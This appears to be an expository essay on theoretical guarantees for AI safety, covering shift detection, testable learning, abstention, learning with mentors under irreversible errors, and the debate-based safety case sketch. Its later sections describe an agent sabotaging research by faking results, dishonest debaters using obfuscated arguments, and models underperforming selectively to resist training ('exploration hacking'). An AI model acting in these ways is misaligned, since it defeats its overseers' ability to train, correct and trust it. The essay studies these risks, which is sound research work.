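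Betting only on the ranks discards information, but some must be discarded. *Betting on Moments* (2026) notes that a betting scheme that can react to the full data and is fair whenever the data are exchangeable can never win or lose. *Testing exchangeability by pairwise betting* (2023) describes two other betting methods as alternatives to the conformal one.

Vovk and colleagues trained models to predict the quality of white wines, then switched to red wines and measured how long the test took to reach a capital of 100. The median delay was 29 red wines when the score was a wine's distance from the training data, 55 when it was the signed prediction error of a small neural network, and 720 when it was the absolute error of another model. With that last score, the test raised no alarm during all 1,000 red wines in at least a quarter of runs.

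The 1% limit covers only false alarms. An alarm is strong evidence that the data have changed, but the data can also change without triggering one, because the test can miss a shift that barely affects the chosen score. Missing such a shift can be useful when the score is the prediction error, since a shift that doesn't change the errors may not require retraining. But the supplier would then need the right label for each order. A score that uses only the contents of an order doesn't need labels, but it would miss buyers whose dangerous orders look like everyone else's.

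Later shifts also tend to take longer to detect. The gambler gradually loses capital before a shift and has to win it back afterward. As the new cases join the pool used for ranking, they also begin to look normal. Vovk and colleagues address the lost capital by comparing the gambler's current capital with its earlier values instead of its starting value. This detects late shifts faster but gives a weaker guarantee, which covers how often false alarms occur instead of whether one ever does.

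*Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) keeps the stronger guarantee. Its method compares each new case with a fixed reference set, which later cases can't contaminate, and sets aside some of the capital to start a new gambler at every round. When a shift came after 4,000 to 8,000 normal cases, the method detected it two to five times faster than earlier methods.

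A fixed reference set is only a sample of normal cases, so errors in the sample can cause false alarms. Liu and colleagues subtract a penalty from every bet to prevent this. With 1,000 reference cases and 99% confidence in the set, a simple version of the penalty keeps the test from detecting any shift that moves the average rank by less than about five percentage points. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is then about 2%, with 1% from the betting and 1% from a misleading reference set.

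*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) applies a related test to language models that screen for unsafe content. The test reuses one reference set, and the paper doesn't prove that the bets remain fair, so the low false-alarm rate was measured on the tested data streams but isn't a proven bound. At one setting, the test detected every shift for classifiers built on encoder models, but only 57% to 77% of shifts for those built on decoder models, the type used in chatbots.

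### Testing a learner's assumptions about its inputs

Some learning algorithms are fast only when the inputs follow a convenient distribution, such as the Gaussian bell curve. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan (2022), in *Testing distributional assumptions of learning algorithms*, pair such a learner with a tester that examines the data first. If the distribution is as assumed, the tester must be likely to accept. For any other distribution, it must be unlikely that the tester accepts but the learner misses its guarantee.

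The tester checks only the properties of the data that the learner's proof uses. For halfspaces, which are rules that add up weighted inputs and compare the total with a threshold, these properties are low-degree moments, such as averages, variances and correlations. Data with the right moments can pass even if their distribution differs from a Gaussian in other ways. The tester therefore doesn't need to establish that the data are Gaussian, which is impossible from a finite sample under a strict measure of closeness.

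A pass certifies a relative guarantee, that the learned rule's error is close to the lowest error of any halfspace. A holdout test can't establish this, because it can show that the learned rule is wrong 30% of the time, but not whether another halfspace would be wrong only 5% of the time. However, the supplier needs to know the learned rule's own error rate, which a holdout test measures directly. Both methods still assume i.i.d. data.

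For halfspaces, later work made testing and learning together about as fast as the best known learning algorithms. For some other classes, testing and learning together takes far longer than learning alone. For example, algorithms can learn convex regions with n inputs in time that grows roughly like 2^√n, but any algorithm that also tests the assumption needs time that grows at least like 2^(cn), for some constant c. So an assumption that makes learning practical can still be impractical to check.

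Researchers have since extended the approach to assumptions about label noise and to algorithms that don't learn. *Distribution-Robust Halfspace Testing* (2026) calls these algorithms "self-certifying" because they check whether their own assumptions hold.

### Certifying a rule for a new population

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, allow the deployment data to differ from the training data in any way. The learner gets labelled training cases and a sample of unlabelled cases from deployment. It then either refuses or returns a rule whose error in deployment is, with high probability, below a chosen limit. If the inputs have the same distribution in training and deployment, the learner must, with high probability, return a rule.

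One of their methods measures how often new cases fall where the training data leave the answer uncertain. Suppose that among the supplier's past orders, every order scoring below 61 was safe and every order scoring above 62 was dangerous. Every threshold that fits these orders gives the same answers outside the gap between 61 and 62. The firm then collects 3,000 orders from a new country, without having a chemist label them, and finds none in the gap. By the 3/n rule, it can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of orders from that country are in the gap. Any threshold that fits the old orders is therefore wrong on fewer than 0.1% of the new ones.

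This is an absolute bound under distribution shift, but it depends on the same threshold being perfect in both countries. If the new country bans a chemical that is legal at home, orders with familiar scores will have different right answers, and unlabelled data can't reveal this. When no rule is perfect in both places, Klivans and colleagues can only guarantee an error of about a constant times λ, plus a small margin. Here λ is the lowest sum of training and deployment error that any single rule achieves. They prove that some dependence on λ is unavoidable, and measuring λ would require labels from deployment.

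The check can also reject a harmless shift, because acceptance is guaranteed only when the inputs match. The amount of computation it needs depends on the class of rules. Klivans and colleagues give efficient methods for several classes, including halfspaces and decision trees with suitable training distributions, but for convex regions the computation is again exponential in the number of inputs.

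### Abstaining on unfamiliar cases

Refusing to return any rule is wasteful if only some of the new cases are unfamiliar. In *Beyond Perturbations* (2020), Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues present a learner that answers some cases and abstains on the rest. It uses labelled training cases and a batch of unlabelled new cases. An adversary may have chosen the new cases after inspecting the trained rule.

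The Rejectron algorithm starts with a rule that fits the training data. It then searches the class of possible rules for another that agrees with the first on all the training cases but disagrees with it on many of the new ones. It abstains wherever the two disagree, and repeats the search on the remaining cases until it finds no such rule. If the first rule still made many errors on the remaining cases, the true rule would be one of these alternatives, so the search couldn't have ended. This argument requires the true rule to be in the class and to stay the same after training.

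If the supplier uses threshold rules and has 100,000 training orders and a batch of 100,000 new ones, the theorem limits wrong answers to about 1.9% of the batch, with 95% confidence. The same limit applies to unnecessary abstentions, which are abstentions on unaltered orders from the original distribution. Reducing both limits to 0.1% would require about 53 million orders in each set. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that part of this data requirement is unavoidable, because the combined rate of errors and abstentions can fall no faster than the square root of d/n, where n is the number of cases in each set. Without a shift, the error could fall about as fast as d/n.

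The theorem doesn't limit abstentions on new kinds of order, so a learner facing an entirely unfamiliar population may have to send every order to a chemist. Abstentions may also fall mainly on people poorly represented in the training data, and Goldwasser and colleagues warn against using the method where that would be unfair. If the best rule in the class is wrong on up to 1% of cases both before and after the shift, no learner can guarantee a combined rate of errors and abstentions below 10%, up to a constant factor.

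The learner needs to see the new cases because an adversary who finds one mistake can repeat it. For example, a spammer can send thousands of copies of an image that a filter misclassifies. Each copy may look ordinary, but together they form a cluster absent from the training data. In a small experiment with handwritten letters, a version of the algorithm trained on lower-case letters abstained mostly on capitals when the researchers added them. When they instead added repeated copies of letters it had misclassified, it abstained mostly on those.

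### How late is an alarm?

These checks cover different cases. The certificate of Klivans and colleagues applies to the distribution that produced the unlabelled sample. If the supplier samples orders from a new country in May, the certificate covers June only if June's orders come from the same distribution. The May sample can't test this, so the supplier has to make the original assumption again, now about May and June.

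Goldwasser and colleagues avoid this problem by giving a guarantee for the batch itself, but the supplier has to collect the whole batch before answering any order. They suggest that a platform could classify images immediately and run the check daily, so that staff can inspect the images it rejects and remove any offensive ones. This works for an image that does little damage in a day, but it would be too late for a chemical that the supplier had already shipped.

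A monitor that checks each case as it arrives can respond sooner, but it still has to gather evidence. Liu and colleagues prove that if the probability of ever raising a false alarm is capped at a fixed level, the delay in detecting a shift must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the time before the shift. This holds even for a test designed with exact knowledge of how the data will change.

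During such a delay, the supplier's system would keep approving every precursor ordered in a cleaning kit. Suppose these orders rise from one in 10,000 to one in 100 after 10,000 normal orders. A monitor given both rates, but not the date of the change, would need about 380 more orders to raise an alarm if false alarms were limited to 1%. By then the system would have approved about four of the kits.

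Without the alarm, it would approve about 1,000 of them over the next 100,000 orders, but monitoring could keep the supplier well within its ceiling of 100 wrong decisions. A monitor that wasn't set up to look for cleaning kits would take longer to detect the change and might miss it. And if a single kit were enough to make a weapon, even the best possible monitor would probably raise the alarm too late.

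## Irreversible errors and asking for help

An alarm after four wrong approvals comes soon enough only if the supplier can recover from all four. A trap is an action whose bad consequences nobody can undo, such as shipping the last ingredient of a weapon. A learner that finds out what actions do by trying them can't safely find out which ones are traps.

### Heaven or Hell

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with an example called "Heaven or Hell". A learner chooses once between going left and going right. One direction leads to Heaven, where it gets a reward of 1 in every later round whatever it does, and the other leads to Hell, where it gets 0 forever.

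There are two possible environments, one with Heaven on the left and one with Heaven on the right. Suppose the learner goes left with probability p. Over the next T rounds, the best policy earns T in either environment. The learner's expected regret is (1 − p)T if Heaven is on the left and pT if it is on the right. These add up to T, so at least one is T/2 or more. No choice of p gives low regret in both environments, and later data can't help because the learner can't reverse its choice.

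The earlier proof about policy regret used an adversary that tailors a trap to the learner's behavior, but here two fixed environments are enough. Assuming realizability doesn't help, since the problem remains even when the learner's hypothesis class contains only these two environments.

### Assuming that errors are recoverable

Most regret bounds for learners that affect their surroundings avoid this problem by assuming that any error can be made up for later.

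One common assumption is that the learner returns to its starting point at regular intervals. If it chooses between left and right in each of 1,000 episodes, it can try left once, lose at most one episode's reward, and choose correctly in the other 999. The assumption is reasonable for a video game or a simulator, but a supplier can't take back a chemical after a customer has used it.

Other results assume that the learner can get from any state to any other. It can then recover from any mistake, losing only the time it takes to find a way back.

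The least obvious approach measures regret against a policy that starts from the learner's current state, so it doesn't count a fatal error the learner has already made. Once the learner is in Hell, every policy earns 0, so its regret over the next 1,000 rounds is 0. A comparator that had made its own first choice would be 1,000 ahead.

It can also reward dangerous exploration. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) considers agents that are guaranteed to become optimal by this measure in a very wide range of environments. To avoid missing anything, such an agent has to keep trying everything, so every conceivable event, including the agent's own destruction, eventually either happens or becomes impossible for the agent to bring about. The theorem assumes that nobody promises the agent near-maximal rewards forever, because such a promise would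 give it a reason to stop exploring.

### An advisor who avoids traps

If an action is too dangerous to try, the learner has to get information about it some other way. Designers can tell it in advance which actions are traps, or let it ask someone.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) proves a regret bound for a learner that can hand any decision to an advisor and watch what the advisor does. The learner has a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the advisor's behaviour. The advisor must never enter a trap, and in every state it must have at least some small probability of taking an action that is best in the long run.

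The learner samples a hypothesis from its posterior and follows that hypothesis's best policy for a while. If another hypothesis that is still plausible implies that the advisor would never take the learner's next action, that action might be a trap, so the learner delegates to the advisor. In Heaven or Hell, it would delegate the first choice, see the advisor go left, and conclude that Heaven is on the left.

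Delegation becomes rare because each delegation gives the learner, on average, some information about which hypothesis is true, and the learner has only a limited amount to learn. If the time horizon becomes 10,000 times as long, the bound on total regret grows 1,000-fold, while the number of delegations grows only about tenfold.

Regret here is measured against the best possible policy, so the learner can do much better than its advisor. An advisor who picked at random among the safe actions would be good enough. But the bound grows quickly with the number of hypotheses. With 100 hypotheses, two actions and an advisor who takes the best action 1% of the time, the horizon must be at least 5 × 10^18 rounds, ignoring a constant factor, before the guaranteed regret falls to a tenth of its maximum. The bound also assumes that the true environment is among the hypotheses.

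Requiring that the advisor never enter a trap is a strong assumption. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, 2017), an earlier version of the work, calls a slightly weaker form of it unrealistic for humans. The requirement also makes the theory unsuitable for modelling an AI that is supposed to prevent catastrophes, because the advisor must already be able to avoid all of them.

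### Multiplying the chances of survival

If the supplier's system has a 99.999% chance of avoiding catastrophe on each order, its chance of avoiding catastrophe over 100,000 orders is only 37%. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) therefore makes the product of these chances the learner's objective. Regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe in every round minus the learner's. This total regret must approach zero as the number of rounds grows, whereas an ordinary regret bound only requires the average per round to do so.

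The learner never observes these chances, because in real life people see whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. It learns only by asking the mentor, who shows what they would do in the current case.

To use an answer more than once, the learner needs some link between cases. Plaut and colleagues assume local generalization, which means that the mentor's action in one case is nearly as safe in a similar case. If μ(x, a) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe when the learner takes action a in case x, the assumption is that for any two cases x and x′,

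> |μ(x, mentor's action in x) − μ(x, mentor's action in x′)| ≤ L × distance between x and x′

where L is a fixed number. With an L of 1 and a distance of 0.001, copying the mentor's answer from the other case costs at most 0.1 percentage points of safety.

Whether this is true depends on how one measures distance. The 2025 paper gives the example of spots on an X-ray. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot usually carry similar risks of cancer, but if the risk jumps at 3 mm, the assumption fails for a measure based on size alone. The supplier has a harder version of this problem. Two orders may differ in only one ingredient out of twenty, and that ingredient may turn a cleaning product into a poison. A good distance measure would have to put these orders far apart.

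Local generalization alone isn't enough. Suppose each case is a random number between 0 and 1, and the range is divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other carries an average risk of catastrophe of one in 40,000. The mentor knows which action is safe in each section, but learning the answer for one section doesn't help with the others. Over a million rounds, a learner that asks 1,000 questions has to guess in at least 9,000 sections. It takes the dangerous action about 450,000 times, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about one in 77,000, while the mentor's is 100%. Plaut and colleagues use this construction to prove that any learner whose rate of asking falls to zero can face a probability of catastrophe that approaches 100%.

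### When the mentor's policy can be learned

The way out is to assume that the mentor's policy isn't arbitrarily complicated. Both papers then prove that the learner's regret on the product of chances goes to zero while its questions become rare. The 2025 paper also extends the result from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward, in environments where each action affects the next state. Its guarantee needs the following conditions:

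- **Local generalization.** In similar states, copying the mentor's action must lead to the next states with similar probabilities.
- **A mentor policy of bounded complexity.** The policy must be fixed and belong to a class the learner knows. That class needs a finite Littlestone dimension, or a finite VC dimension if the states are also smooth.
- **Smooth states, in the VC case.** In any round, no group of states can be more than a fixed number of times as likely as under some reference distribution. If that number is 10, a group with a reference probability of 1% never has more than a 10% chance of coming up. This stops an adversary from aiming at one exact case.
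- **Full observation.** The learner sees the whole state and can measure exactly how far it is from earlier states in which it asked for help.
- **An available mentor.** The mentor answers every question before the learner has to act.

The learner predicts what the mentor would do using an algorithm much like Hedge, and asks for help at random times to keep its predictions up to date. Before acting on a prediction, it looks for a nearby state in which it asked for help and the mentor took the predicted action. If there isn't one, it asks for help again. The prediction algorithm limits how often the learner departs from the mentor's policy, and the search for a nearby state limits the harm from each departure.

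Suppose a single number describes each state and the horizon becomes 10,000 times as long. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the bound on the number of departures grows about tenfold, but the possible harm from each one falls to a hundredth, so the total possible harm falls to a tenth. The number of questions grows 1,000-fold, so the share of rounds in which the learner asks for help also falls to a tenth.

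Extending the safety bound to reward takes another step, because a learner could lose reward by reaching worse states than the mentor would or by taking worse actions in the states it reaches. Plaut and colleagues bound the two losses separately. The learner never observes the chances of catastrophe, so its behaviour can't depend on them, and the safety bound holds for every definition of catastrophe that satisfies local generalization. If catastrophe is defined as moving into a particular group of states, the bound shows that the learner is hardly more likely than the mentor to end up there. The learner's regret in reward over T rounds is at most T + 1 times a version of the safety regret that adds up the lost chances instead of multiplying. When each state is described by a single number, this bound grows roughly like T^(3/4), so the average regret per round goes to zero.

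As far as Plaut and colleagues know, this is the first such result for environments with traps and infinitely many states. But the number of questions grows quickly with the number of features that describe a state. Ignoring constants, the formula gives about 5,600 questions for 100,000 orders with one feature, and about 59,000 with ten. With ten features, the rate of asking doesn't fall to 1% until the supplier has processed 10^44 orders. An initial set of examples could greatly reduce the number of questions. The proof also assumes that the learner detects unfamiliar cases perfectly, but detecting them reliably is an unsolved problem.

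Asking for help can still be useful without the guarantee. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* tested this in the video game CoinRun, where the goal an agent learns in training can later turn out to be wrong. Letting the agent ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations consistently improved its results.

### Only as safe as the mentor

The guarantee only compares the learner with the mentor. If the mentor has a 99.9% chance of getting through the year and regret is 0.05 percentage points, the learner's chance is 99.85%. If the mentor would enter Hell, the learner can follow and still have zero regret.

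A safety case would therefore need separate evidence about the mentor, but a chemist's record, like a test run, can't rule out very rare disasters. A mentor's errors can also spread. If a chemist approves a disguised precursor once, the learner may treat similar orders as familiar and approve them without asking. Plaut and colleagues think that high-stakes uses of AI should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if none exists, "perhaps it is better to avoid the application altogether."

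### Abstaining without a mentor

A company with thousands of deployed systems may not have enough people to supervise each one. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) replaces the mentor with an option to do nothing. In each round, the learner sees a case and either abstains, which always earns 0, or commits to a policy it already has. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount.

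When losses are unlimited, a single careless experiment can do damage the learner can't recover from, yet many standard algorithms begin by trying each action once. Liaw and Plaut prove that if very unfamiliar cases are common enough, a learner that always commits in the first round can have infinite expected regret. If every case is far from anything familiar, even a cautious learner must either risk a huge loss or give up all the possible gains, much as in Heaven or Hell.

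Several assumptions replace the mentor. Cases must be drawn i.i.d. from a fixed distribution, and abstaining must be safe. There must also be a known familiar case in which committing is beneficial, and the reward for committing must change gradually with distance from that case (a Lipschitz condition). The last two assumptions imply that committing can't be disastrous in a case close to the familiar one.

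The learner abstains on every case whose distance exceeds the natural logarithm of the number of rounds, which is about 11.5 for 100,000 rounds. It divides the region within that distance into small boxes and commits in each box until the results show that committing there does harm. If the reward can fall by 1 for each unit of distance, an experiment near the edge could lose about 11.5, more than ten times the most a round can earn. The learner can risk such losses because it can make up for them over 100,000 rounds.

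So the result doesn't really cover traps. Liaw and Plaut point out that any error in their model stops being catastrophic if the horizon is long enough, which isn't true of a death. The regret bound is also weak for realistic horizons. Leaving out constants, it falls below the number of rounds only after about 24 million rounds with one feature, and about 10^20 with two.

The supplier can abstain fairly safely by refusing an order or holding it for review. But its buyers adapt, so the orders aren't i.i.d., and it rarely finds out what harm an approved order did. A self-driving car on a motorway may have no safe way to abstain.

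### Mentors for systems that know more than they do

People may be able to mentor systems more capable than they are, because a mentor only needs to know one safe action in each case they are asked about. They don't need to know the best action or recognise every dangerous one. For example, a chemist who can't follow an AI's plan for a new synthesis can still refuse to run it. Human mentoring is plausible when stopping is safe, there is time to ask, and the system can tell that it needs to ask. It is much less plausible when the system is halfway through something dangerous to interrupt, or when the mentor can't tell which options are safe.

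It's harder to keep people safe while letting the system outperform them. Plaut and colleagues guarantee only that the learner will do about as well as the mentor. Kosoy's learner can do better than its advisor, but only if the advisor sometimes takes the best action. Whether this is realistic depends on what counts as one action. If an action is a plan with 100 steps and ten options at each, an advisor choosing at random would almost never pick the best plan. If each step is a separate action, a random choice has a 10% chance of being the best one at each step, but the advisor then has to know which individual steps are safe, even when the danger comes from how they combine.

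*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) uses one or more mentors to restrain an agent that otherwise maximises its expected reward. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior includes the possibility of a huge loss, −L. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain and much to lose from trying anything new. Whenever its expected value falls to −1 or below, a mentor takes over. Mentors also take over at random, less and less often, so the agent can learn from strategies it wouldn't have tried.

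The agent eventually does at least about as well as its best mentor in almost all rounds. This comparison starts from the agent's current position, so it could hold even after the agent had fallen into Hell. A separate theorem guards against this by showing that, if L is large enough, the agent's own policy never causes a given kind of event before a mentor has caused it. The required L doubles with each extra bit in the length of the shortest program that can recognise the event.

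Protecting against an event that takes 100 bits to describe requires L to be at least about 10^30, even without a constant factor. The bound on the number of rounds in which the agent hands over control for safety is proportional to L, so it would also be around 10^30 or more. The agent might hand over far less often in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this. The agent is also impossible to compute exactly, and its prior has to include the true environment.

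The agent can't tell good novelty from bad, so the theorem blocks a good result along with the catastrophes if the result requires abilities that no mentor has and a short program can recognise it. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest using trusted AI systems as mentors, which would raise the limit on what the agent can achieve. Somebody would then have to show that those systems are safe, perhaps by formal verification. Ebtekar and Cohen also warn that the agent might build a successor without the handcuffs, and that a mentor who took over the original agent might be unable to stop the successor.

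Systems can surpass their supervisors more easily when the harm from errors is limited. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) studies a learner that is penalized for each expert answer it sees and learns to correct those answers. If the corrections bring a steady gain, the learner eventually does better than it would by following the expert. The proof assumes that losses are bounded and that the learner's decisions don't affect later cases. If the environment contains traps, meaning errors that can't be undone, a learner that overrules the expert may discover that the expert was right only after making an irreversible error.

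Another option is to have AI systems help the human mentor by debating each other. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) proves that the number of mistakes such a debate makes is at most the sum of the two debaters' worst-case regrets. If these are 20 and 30, the debate produces at most 50 wrong answers. That would be an excellent record for a mentor whose mistakes do little harm, but a single wrong answer about a trap could cause a catastrophe.

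## Low-stakes deployment and the debate safety case

In 2021 Christiano set out a precise goal for low-stakes settings, where a small number of mistakes cannot do much damage. He argued that developers can largely ignore distribution shift in these settings if they keep retraining the system on the cases it encounters. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute later sketched a full safety case based on this argument.

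### The cost of adapting late

Suppose the supplier starts selling in a new country and its system misjudges a popular local product. The system repeats the mistake until chemists have corrected some of its decisions and the firm has retrained it. If each mistake does little harm, the total harm over this period is also small. But the system must not be able to do lasting damage before the retraining takes effect, for example by corrupting the training process.

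To state the goal, suppose the system makes T decisions. Let U_t(y) be the expected utility, or overall value of what happens, if the system outputs y at step t and an aligned system makes every later decision. An aligned system here means one with similar abilities that does what its developers intend. The stakes, ρ (rho), are the most that a single output can change this utility. The latency, k, is the number of decisions that pass before developers can retrain the system on a given case. Christiano's goal is

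> shortfall from an aligned system ≤ constant × ρk√T

The shortfall splits into one loss for each decision. Suppose an aligned system would output a_t at step t, but the actual system outputs y_t. If the aligned system took over immediately afterwards, its next output would be a_(t+1), so U_t(y_t) equals U_(t+1)(a_(t+1)). When we add up the losses, these equal terms cancel, which leaves the difference between always being aligned and what actually happened:

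> total shortfall = sum over all t of [U_t(a_t) − U_t(y_t)]

Each term is at most ρ, so this is an online learning problem like the one Hedge solves. If k is 1 and the loss is convex (roughly, bowl-shaped, so that moving downhill leads to the lowest point), gradient descent keeps the sum within a constant times ρ√T of what the best fixed model would achieve. Christiano expects longer latencies to work in much the same way, and his goal allows an extra factor of k for them.

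Unlike external regret, this comparison includes the effects of each decision on later cases, because U_t counts them. Traps therefore make ρ large. In Heaven or Hell, ρ is about as large as T, so the bound is useless.

With ρ = 1 and a million decisions, the maximum possible loss is 1,000,000. Ignoring constants, a latency of 10 gives a bound of 10 × 1,000 = 10,000, or 1% of that maximum. A latency of 1,000 gives a bound of 1,000,000, which is uninformative because it equals the maximum. As a fraction of the maximum loss, the bound is k/√T, so a developer with a latency of 1,000 would need ten billion decisions to reduce it to 1%.

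For convex losses, the developer can do better by running 1,000 learners in rotation, so that each one makes every thousandth decision and gets its feedback before its next turn. Each learner makes 1,000 decisions and has a regret of about 32, for a total of about 32,000, or 3.2%. Slow retraining is therefore less of an obstacle in theory than the factor of k suggests, although each learner uses only a thousandth of the data.

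Neither version would help the supplier much. For 100,000 orders, counting each wrong decision as 1, the bound is about 316 even with retraining after every order, which is above the supplier's ceiling of 100. Approving a dangerous precursor is also not a low-stakes decision.

### Neural networks without convexity

The loss of a neural network is not convex, so the theorem about gradient descent doesn't apply. Christiano still expects a similar bound, for three reasons. First, if gradient descent fails to find the best network, that limits aligned and misaligned systems alike, so the fair comparison is with the best model that training can find. Second, any satisfactory alignment method must come with an explanation of why an aligned model is not much harder to find than a misaligned one, and that explanation would provide most of the argument for the bound. Third, the experiments he knew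 of broadly fitted the theory, and he said he would change his mind if new ones didn't.

These are reasons to look for such a bound, but they are not a proof that a safety case could cite. The second reason assumes that somebody has already solved a hard part of the problem. Five years later there is still no proof. Resolution, a nonprofit research organisation launched in June 2026, notes that guarantees of convergence to safe behaviour exist for some reinforcement learning algorithms but not for neural networks. It hopes to prove guarantees under certain assumptions about training, and then to bring real training as close to those assumptions as it can. It doesn't plan to prove a convergence guarantee for neural networks.

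Christiano's argument also assumes that developers can score each decision correctly. He accepts that nobody can calculate U_t exactly, since some consequences take years to appear, and he would settle for doing as well as an aligned system in expectation. But if people can't tell good decisions from bad ones, retraining doesn't help, and AI could make the world worse through thousands of small, low-stakes changes that nobody understands. Developers therefore still need a good training objective under the low-stakes assumption, and debate is one proposed way to provide it.

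### A research agent trained by debate

In a debate, two AI systems argue about the answer to a question, a human judge decides who won, and training rewards the winner. Most versions are recursive, meaning that one system splits its claim into subclaims, the debate continues on one of these, and the judge rules only on the last and simplest. Researchers hope that honest answers will win because the opponent can point out any lie.

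The main known weakness of debate is the obfuscated argument, which contains a flaw that neither side can find. For example, a dishonest debater might claim that a 600-digit number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can quickly test whether the number is prime, but the test doesn't reveal its factors. The dishonest debater divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. At least one of these subclaims is false, but the honest debater would have to factor the number to know which. If honest debaters lose whenever they can't point to the flaw, a dishonest debater can win with an argument like this.

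*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by Buhl and colleagues, uses a newer version called prover-estimator debate. The prover gives an answer and splits it into subclaims, and the estimator only has to give each one a probability. The prover then chooses a subclaim to examine further and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low, earning a reward if it is right. In the example, the estimator can give each of the ten subclaims a 10% chance of being false. A prover that hasn't located the factors can't earn a reward by finding an error in these estimates.

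The sketch concerns an AI agent that does research for an AI company. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection, for perhaps 12 hours at a time, on a question that would take people one to two weeks. It sends back something like a research paper, and the company then resets the data centre. The sketch focuses on the danger that the agent sabotages the research, for example by faking results. Buhl and colleagues rest the argument on four claims:

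1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium, in which neither could gain much by switching to a different policy.
2. In any such equilibrium, the agent is wrong on at most a small share of questions, ε′.
3. Continued training during deployment keeps the error rate below a slightly higher limit, ε.
4. The agent can't cause an unacceptable outcome with an error rate of ε.

The table sorts the support for each claim by kind, a division that Buhl and colleagues do not make themselves.

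| Claim | Relative guarantee | Assumption about the world | Empirical evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Equilibrium | Neither debater could do much better with another policy | None about the questions, but training must be able to find the equilibrium | Rewards have levelled off; tests for unexplored strategies, which don't yet exist in reliable form |
| 2. Few errors | Answers match those of an ideal computation | The ideal computation gives true answers | Trial debates on questions with known answers |
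| 3. Stable error rate | Low regret as the questions change | The judges remain accurate on new questions | Checks that retraining is frequent enough and reaches every copy |
| 4. Tolerable errors | None | Sabotage takes many bad actions, and separate runs can't coordinate | Threat modelling by experts |

The assumption that gradient descent reaches an equilibrium is about training rather than the environment, so it fits none of the columns well. It is also among the least certain parts of the argument. The sketch has several gaps, and AISI's alignment team writes sketches like this one to find them, according to the research agenda UK AISI published in May 2025.

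### Strategies the debaters never try

To support the first claim, the developer would need a proof that two debaters with realistic computing power can reach an equilibrium, and signs that training has stopped improving them. But training can stop improving the debaters when small changes to their policies no longer help, even though a very different policy would do much better.

This happened during the development of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. Geoffrey Irving, a co-author of the safety case, described the problem in an interview that Tom Reed recorded in June 2026 for 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. Some versions looked superhuman when they played against themselves and earlier versions, but lost badly to a human. The developers could see the failure and fix it because a strong human player was available. If debaters argue better than any person, nobody can test them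 this way.

A model could also prevent training from improving it by avoiding certain strategies. Researchers call this exploration hacking. Reinforcement learning can reinforce only what a model does. Suppose a debater can make a winning counterargument but uses it in only one debate in a billion, because it would reveal something the debater is hiding. After a million training debates, the debater has almost certainly never used the argument, so training has never rewarded it. The reward curve would still level off as if the debater had reached its best play.

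Buhl and colleagues therefore require an exploration guarantee, meaning evidence that the debaters are not giving up large rewards from strategies they haven't tried. This relative guarantee is unusually demanding because its comparison class includes strategies that nobody has observed. One suggested test freezes the prover and continues training the estimator against it. If the prover's reward hardly falls, the estimator was probably not holding back much. However, an estimator that deliberately avoids its best arguments could keep avoiding them during the extra training.

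Evidence published since then makes the gap look more serious. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models to underperform selectively. The models resisted reinforcement learning meant to bring out their abilities in biosecurity and AI research tasks, while still performing well on related tasks. Because the researchers trained this resistance into the models, the experiment doesn't show how often it would arise by itself. But current frontier models also reasoned explicitly about suppressing their exploration when they knew enough about their training, and did so more often when they picked up this information indirectly from their environment. A reward that has levelled off is therefore weak evidence that training has reached an equilibrium.

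Buhl and colleagues point out that an exploration guarantee would still be easier to define than an absence of scheming, because it concerns only the rewards a model could have earned. But it is useful only if the rewards are right, because thorough exploration under a bad reward leads a model to exploit the reward's faults.

### An ideal computation as the comparator

Nobody can check most of the agent's answers directly, which is why the developer uses debate. The second claim therefore compares the agent with an ideal computation, M, which would break an answer into subclaims in every possible way, follow every branch to the end, and ask simulated human judges about every final subclaim. Even if each claim were broken down in only one way, splitting it into ten subclaims over six levels would lead to a million final judgments. A debate follows only one path, much as a single game of Go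 follows one path through all possible games but still gives some evidence of who plays better.

If debate works, its answers nearly match those of M. This is a relative guarantee, and it limits the agent's errors only as far as M is right:

> agent's error rate ≤ rate of disagreement with M + M's error rate

If the agent disagrees with M on 1% of questions and M is wrong on 3%, the agent is wrong on at most 4%. If M is wrong on 30%, the agent could be wrong on 31% even though debate has worked as intended. As with regret, the proof can bound the rate of disagreement, but M's error rate depends on the world.

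Buhl and colleagues identify three reasons to doubt M. Its structure might be unsuitable for finding the truth. An experienced researcher may correctly sense that a project is unpromising without being able to give a step-by-step argument. More worryingly, a false claim might survive if the prover uses one word in two senses. The prover could argue in one branch that a model is "safe" because it refuses direct requests, and in another that a "safe" model needs no monitoring. A judge who sees only one branch would miss the switch. Some older forms of debate punish such inconsistencies by letting a debater cross-examine its opponent, but prover-estimator debate doesn't.

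The human judgments might also be wrong. Random mistakes should average out in training, but a mistake that most people make will not. The judges are also simulated, so the simulation must accurately imitate people. The developer could test judges in mathematics, where the right answers are available, but the judges might do worse on vaguer questions.

Finally, training only comes close to an equilibrium, so debate reproduces a slightly altered version of M. The safety case needs stability, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of subclaims don't overturn the conclusion. Buhl and colleagues left the evidence for stability blank.

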